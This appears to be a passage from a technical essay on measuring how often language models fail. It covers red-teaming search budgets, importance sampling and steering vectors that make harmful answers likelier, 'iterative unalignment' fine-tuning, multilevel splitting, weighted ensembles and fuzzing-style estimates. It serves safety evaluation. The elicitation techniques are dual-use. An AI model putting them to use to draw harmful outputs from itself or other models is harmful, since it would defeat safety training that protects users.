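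Every search should run to the end of its budget, even after the judge flags an answer. People, or a second judge that the search never uses, would then check the flagged answers without knowing which search produced them. The main result would be the number of calls before the first confirmed failure, shown as a curve over the whole budget. Sampling new answers to each successful prompt would show how often the model fails on it. The tester should count retests and duplicate prompts sent to the target model as calls, and report tokens and calls to the rewriting model separately.

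If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, blind sampling with 2,000 calls finds a failure in about 18% of runs. If another search method doubled that to 36%, the tester would need about 92 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing four search methods this way would take 736,000 calls, or a little over one per second for a week. That is expensive for a closed model with long answers but feasible for a small open model with short ones.

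## What found failures say about those not found

The better a search gets at finding failures, the more the share of its queries that fail overstates the model's failure rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 from the original source belongs to a risky group that fails 10% of the time, and no other prompt ever fails. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If a search draws half its prompts from the risky group, 5% of its queries will fail, which is 500 times the true rate. If it later draws 90% from that group, the share rises to 9%, although the model has not changed.

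### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling, the weighting that Wu and Hilton use, corrects for this. If the original source produces prompt x with probability p(x), the search draws it with probability q(x), and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n queries is

(1/n) × (h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) × p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)).

In the example, the search draws each risky prompt 500 times as often as the source does, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, which turns 5% back into 1 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the search has some chance of drawing every prompt that can cause a failure.

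Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ²/n) × ((1 − r)/r + χ²/r).

Here μ is the true failure rate and r is the share of search queries that produce failures. The quantity χ² measures how unevenly the search covers the different failures, and it is zero if the search finds them in their original proportions. With r = 5%, χ² = 0 and 2,000 queries, the typical error is about 10% of the true rate. Blind sampling would need about a million queries for the same precision.

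Uneven coverage can ruin the estimate without any visible sign. Suppose there is a second risky group, as common and as failure-prone as the first, but the search draws from it only once in 100,000 queries. The true rate is then 2 in 10,000. In 99.8% of runs with 2,000 queries, the search finds no failure from the second group, and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.2%, it finds one, which gets a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 5%. The average over all runs is still correct because these rare overestimates offset the common underestimates.

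Drawing a tenth of the prompts from the original source limits every weight to at most 10, so the occasional overestimate shrinks to about 0.5%. However, 98% of runs would still miss the second group.

### Using CMA-ES to draw the samples

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, so it could supply q. In the simplest case, the source also draws numbers from a normal distribution and decodes them into text. The weight is then the ratio of the two densities, and decoding doesn't affect it because the tester weights the numbers instead of the text. But this gives the failure rate on text decoded from random numbers, which is mostly odd strings of tokens that few users would type.

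For a realistic source of prompts, the tester needs the probability of the text itself under both distributions. Many lists of numbers decode to the same prompt, so q is their total probability. With nearest-token decoding, q is the share of the normal distribution that falls inside the prompt's cell, which has no simple formula. The tester could estimate it by decoding random draws, but measuring a prompt that appears once in a billion draws would take billions of draws. A search over 20 numbers also cannot reach most prompts, and no weighting can account for failures on those prompts.

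The weights have infinite variance if the search distribution's standard deviation in some direction is about 0.7 times the source's or less. The estimate does too if failures extend far enough in that direction. A converged CMA-ES distribution is usually much narrower than this, so the tester would also need to freeze the distribution while it is still wide, mix in prompts from the source, and draw fresh samples. There seems to be no published test of CMA-ES in this role.

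Templates with a table of probabilities for each blank avoid the decoding problem, because q is the product of the table entries. But small differences between the search's probabilities and the source's multiply across blanks. If the search makes the chosen word 1.5 times less likely than the source does in each of 20 blanks, the weight is about 3,300.

### Repeated sampling of one prompt

The same correction applies to the outputs of a single prompt, where researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark, with no attack wording added. For each request, they generated one greedy output, taking the most probable token at every step, and 10,000 random outputs.

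| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

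Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, because one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough for a request to be counted. False alarms were probably rarer than that, at least on Phi-4 and Olmo, because the figures for those models are much lower.

To avoid generating 10,000 outputs per request, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model. They add a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. To keep the copy close to the original, they also mix the two models' token probabilities and switch back to the original after a certain number of tokens. They choose all the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

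The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any failures. The method needs white-box access.

Its accuracy for the rarest failures is less certain. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful output, so it could not check probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion.

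The method also shows how much a failure probability depends on wording. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to attack the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewrite raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Sampling each prompt once would not reveal a difference between the original and a rewrite with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

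Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates to guide a search. An evolution strategy could then have a graded score to work with long before the first failure. At 500 samples per prompt, however, 2,000 samples would cover only four prompts.

They also used their estimates to predict how often the worst prompt in a new set would fail. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1% of prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. The predictions were accurate on held-out rewrites, but they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request probably had rewrites in both sets. Prompts found by an adaptive search would be a poor basis for such a prediction, because F has to describe the prompts the model will actually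 receive.

### Training a copy to fail more often

Yang and colleagues go further and change the model's weights. Their method, iterative unalignment, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current copy of the model.
2. Use gradients to raise a surrogate score, which increases as the event becomes more likely, while penalising differences from the original model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven, and relax it if they are even enough.
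4. After 300 rounds, draw fresh outputs and weight them as before.

They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, with that token's log-probability as the surrogate. On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed on average more than 800 times less compute than blind sampling, including the compute for training.

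The savings were much smaller for events made of several tokens. The best saving was 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the more common of these events, the method took more computation than blind sampling because of its training. Two cross-entropy baselines, which, like evolution strategies, use no gradients, helped on some short outputs but gave no measurable advantage on single-token events in outputs of 50 tokens.

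None of the events was a harmful action, because Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could check. A harmful behaviour would need its own surrogate. If the behaviour can happen in several ways and the surrogate misses one, training may make that way even rarer in the copy. The weights of the observed outputs can look roughly equal while the estimate leaves out a large part of the risk, as in the example with two risky groups.

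### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a graded score s and a series of rising levels L₁ to L_K, the last of which marks a failure:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

In the adaptive version, the search chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population from the original source and score it.
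2. Set the next level so that a fixed share, such as 10%, reaches it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes one below the level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, and multiply the shares.

With 500 candidates and a share of 10%, four levels reach a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That takes 2,000 scores plus those needed for the random changes. This saves as much as a staged search and also gives the tester a probability. An evolution strategy also discards low scorers, but its mutations don't preserve the source distribution, so multiplying the surviving shares doesn't give a failure rate. The fourth step of multilevel splitting has to accept changes at rates that preserve that distribution. Neither method can get past a plateau where all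 the scores are equal.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often random input makes a small model choose a particular token. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so it distinguishes between inputs even when the model is far from choosing the target. They searched over the model's internal activations instead of text. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over text often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting largely avoided this problem. Its estimates were also less biased than those of the best earlier activation-based method, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token.

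An estimate from searching over activations depends on a statistical model fitted to normal activations, and an activation that produces the target token may not correspond to any text. The tester may then have a failure probability but no prompt that demonstrates the failure. The experiments used models with one to four layers, inputs of independent random tokens, and a single target token. Real prompts have structure, and a harmful answer can take many forms over hundreds of tokens, so the results may not carry over to unsafe outputs.

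### Weighted ensembles

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partial answers to a fixed prompt. They generate many answers at once, pausing every few tokens to sort them into groups. They then continue about the same number of answers from each group, dividing the group's total weight equally among them.

Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers have begun to refuse and two have not. If the tester gives each group 50 places, each answer in the first group has a weight of 0.0196 and each answer in the second has a weight of 0.0004. If five answers in the second group turn out harmful and none in the first do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise.

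They tested several ways of grouping on a small story-writing model. For the prompt in the table, about 1 story in 80,000 was toxic.

| Basis for grouping | Estimates of zero | Final stories that were toxic | Efficiency relative to blind sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, then toxicity score | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score only | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |

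Grouping by toxicity score alone produced the most toxic stories, but its estimates were less precise than those from blind sampling. Early in a story, the score is a poor predictor of how the story will end, so the method keeps copying a few partial stories that happen to score high. The final stories then have few independent origins, so a search that is very good at producing failures can still be a poor way to measure how often they occur.

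Liu and colleagues used 1,024 samples per estimate on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Their estimates were closer when they first grouped by hidden states than when they used either of two methods that sample from an altered distribution. But in two of the three reported categories, plain sampling had found harmful answers 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. Failures this common don't need a special method, and the reported spread of the estimates was no smaller than plain sampling would give with the same number of samples.

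Grouping by hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Grouping by a judge's score doesn't, but the tester must still be able to make the model continue a partial answer, which a simple chat interface may not allow.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six times more common, and then estimated its new probability from the same samples. The methods with altered distributions underestimated it by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the original event. The ensembles that used hidden states were within about 2%. The same problem would affect a tester who ran an evolution strategy with one judge and later reused its results with a broader one.

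### Kinds of failure not yet seen

The methods so far estimate how often a known type of event occurs. Software testers have a way of estimating how likely they are to find something new. In fuzzing, a program runs on huge numbers of generated inputs while the tester looks for crashes. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats this like an ecologist's survey, with each new behaviour of the program as a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new species is

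U = f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs. To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of species i. The expected chance of something new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all species, while the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. For large n these are almost equal.

Böhme's example is a week-long test of an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 execution paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. They apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

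A tester could apply the formula to blind samples from a language model. If 2,000 queries produced nine kinds of failure, and four of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next query reveals a new kind would be about 4/2,000, or 0.2%. If there were no failures, the tester would have to count kinds of harmless answer as well, and the estimate would depend on how finely the tester distinguished them. It is close to 1 when the distinctions are so fine that nearly every answer is new, and it can fall to zero when they are very coarse, even though 2,000 samples without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 0.15%.

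An adaptive search violates the formula's assumption that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose four kinds of failure have each been seen once, and the search mutates the four prompts that caused them. If each mutated prompt causes the same kind of failure as its original, none of the kinds has a count of one any more. The estimate then falls to zero, even though the mutations gave no information about the kinds not yet found.

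Fuzzers that keep and mutate inputs that reach new code have the same problem. The fuzzer in Böhme's example is of this type. A related formula, applied after ten minutes, predicted that it would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by fifteen minutes, but it covered 83.3%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the problem adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. They found that estimators designed for a fixed source substantially underestimate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

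Later work has not fully solved this problem. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) used eight programs to test three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing. On average, one was too low by a factor of more than 2,000, and the other two were too high by factors of about 30 and 70. These were 24-hour campaigns on software that runs many times a second, so estimates from a few thousand queries to a language model are unlikely to be more accurate.

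They did improve the estimate for a fixed source. One input can reach hundreds of new parts of a program, which inflates f₁, so they count the inputs that reach a part seen only once instead of counting the parts. The same change would help if one long answer could contain several kinds of harm.

### When a search finds nothing

If 2,000 prompts drawn blindly from the source produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. An adaptive search that finds no failures in 2,000 queries gives no such bound, because most of its prompts did not come from the source. If one in 12 did, those 167 prompts show only that the rate is below about 1.8%.

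A search that finds nothing can be evidence that a failure is absent, depending on how often the search finds failures that exist. Suppose it finds a certain kind of failure in 90% of runs on models known to have it. If one run on a new model finds nothing, the odds that the model has that kind of failure are divided by ten. A tester who had put the probability at 50% would lower it to 9%. If the search succeeds in only 20% of runs, the probability falls to 44%.

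To measure this success rate, a tester could train known failures into an open model and run the search on it with the same encoding, judge and budget. The result applies only to failures about as hard to find as the planted ones, and those that remain after safety training may be harder. The tester should also check whether scores varied during the run that found no failures, because if every answer scored zero, the search only moved at random.

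Repeating a search that found no failures adds less evidence than these figures suggest. The runs share an encoding, a judge and often their starting prompts, so whatever made one run miss a failure may make the others miss it too. For example, if the encoding cannot produce a prompt that triggers a particular failure, more runs will not find that failure.
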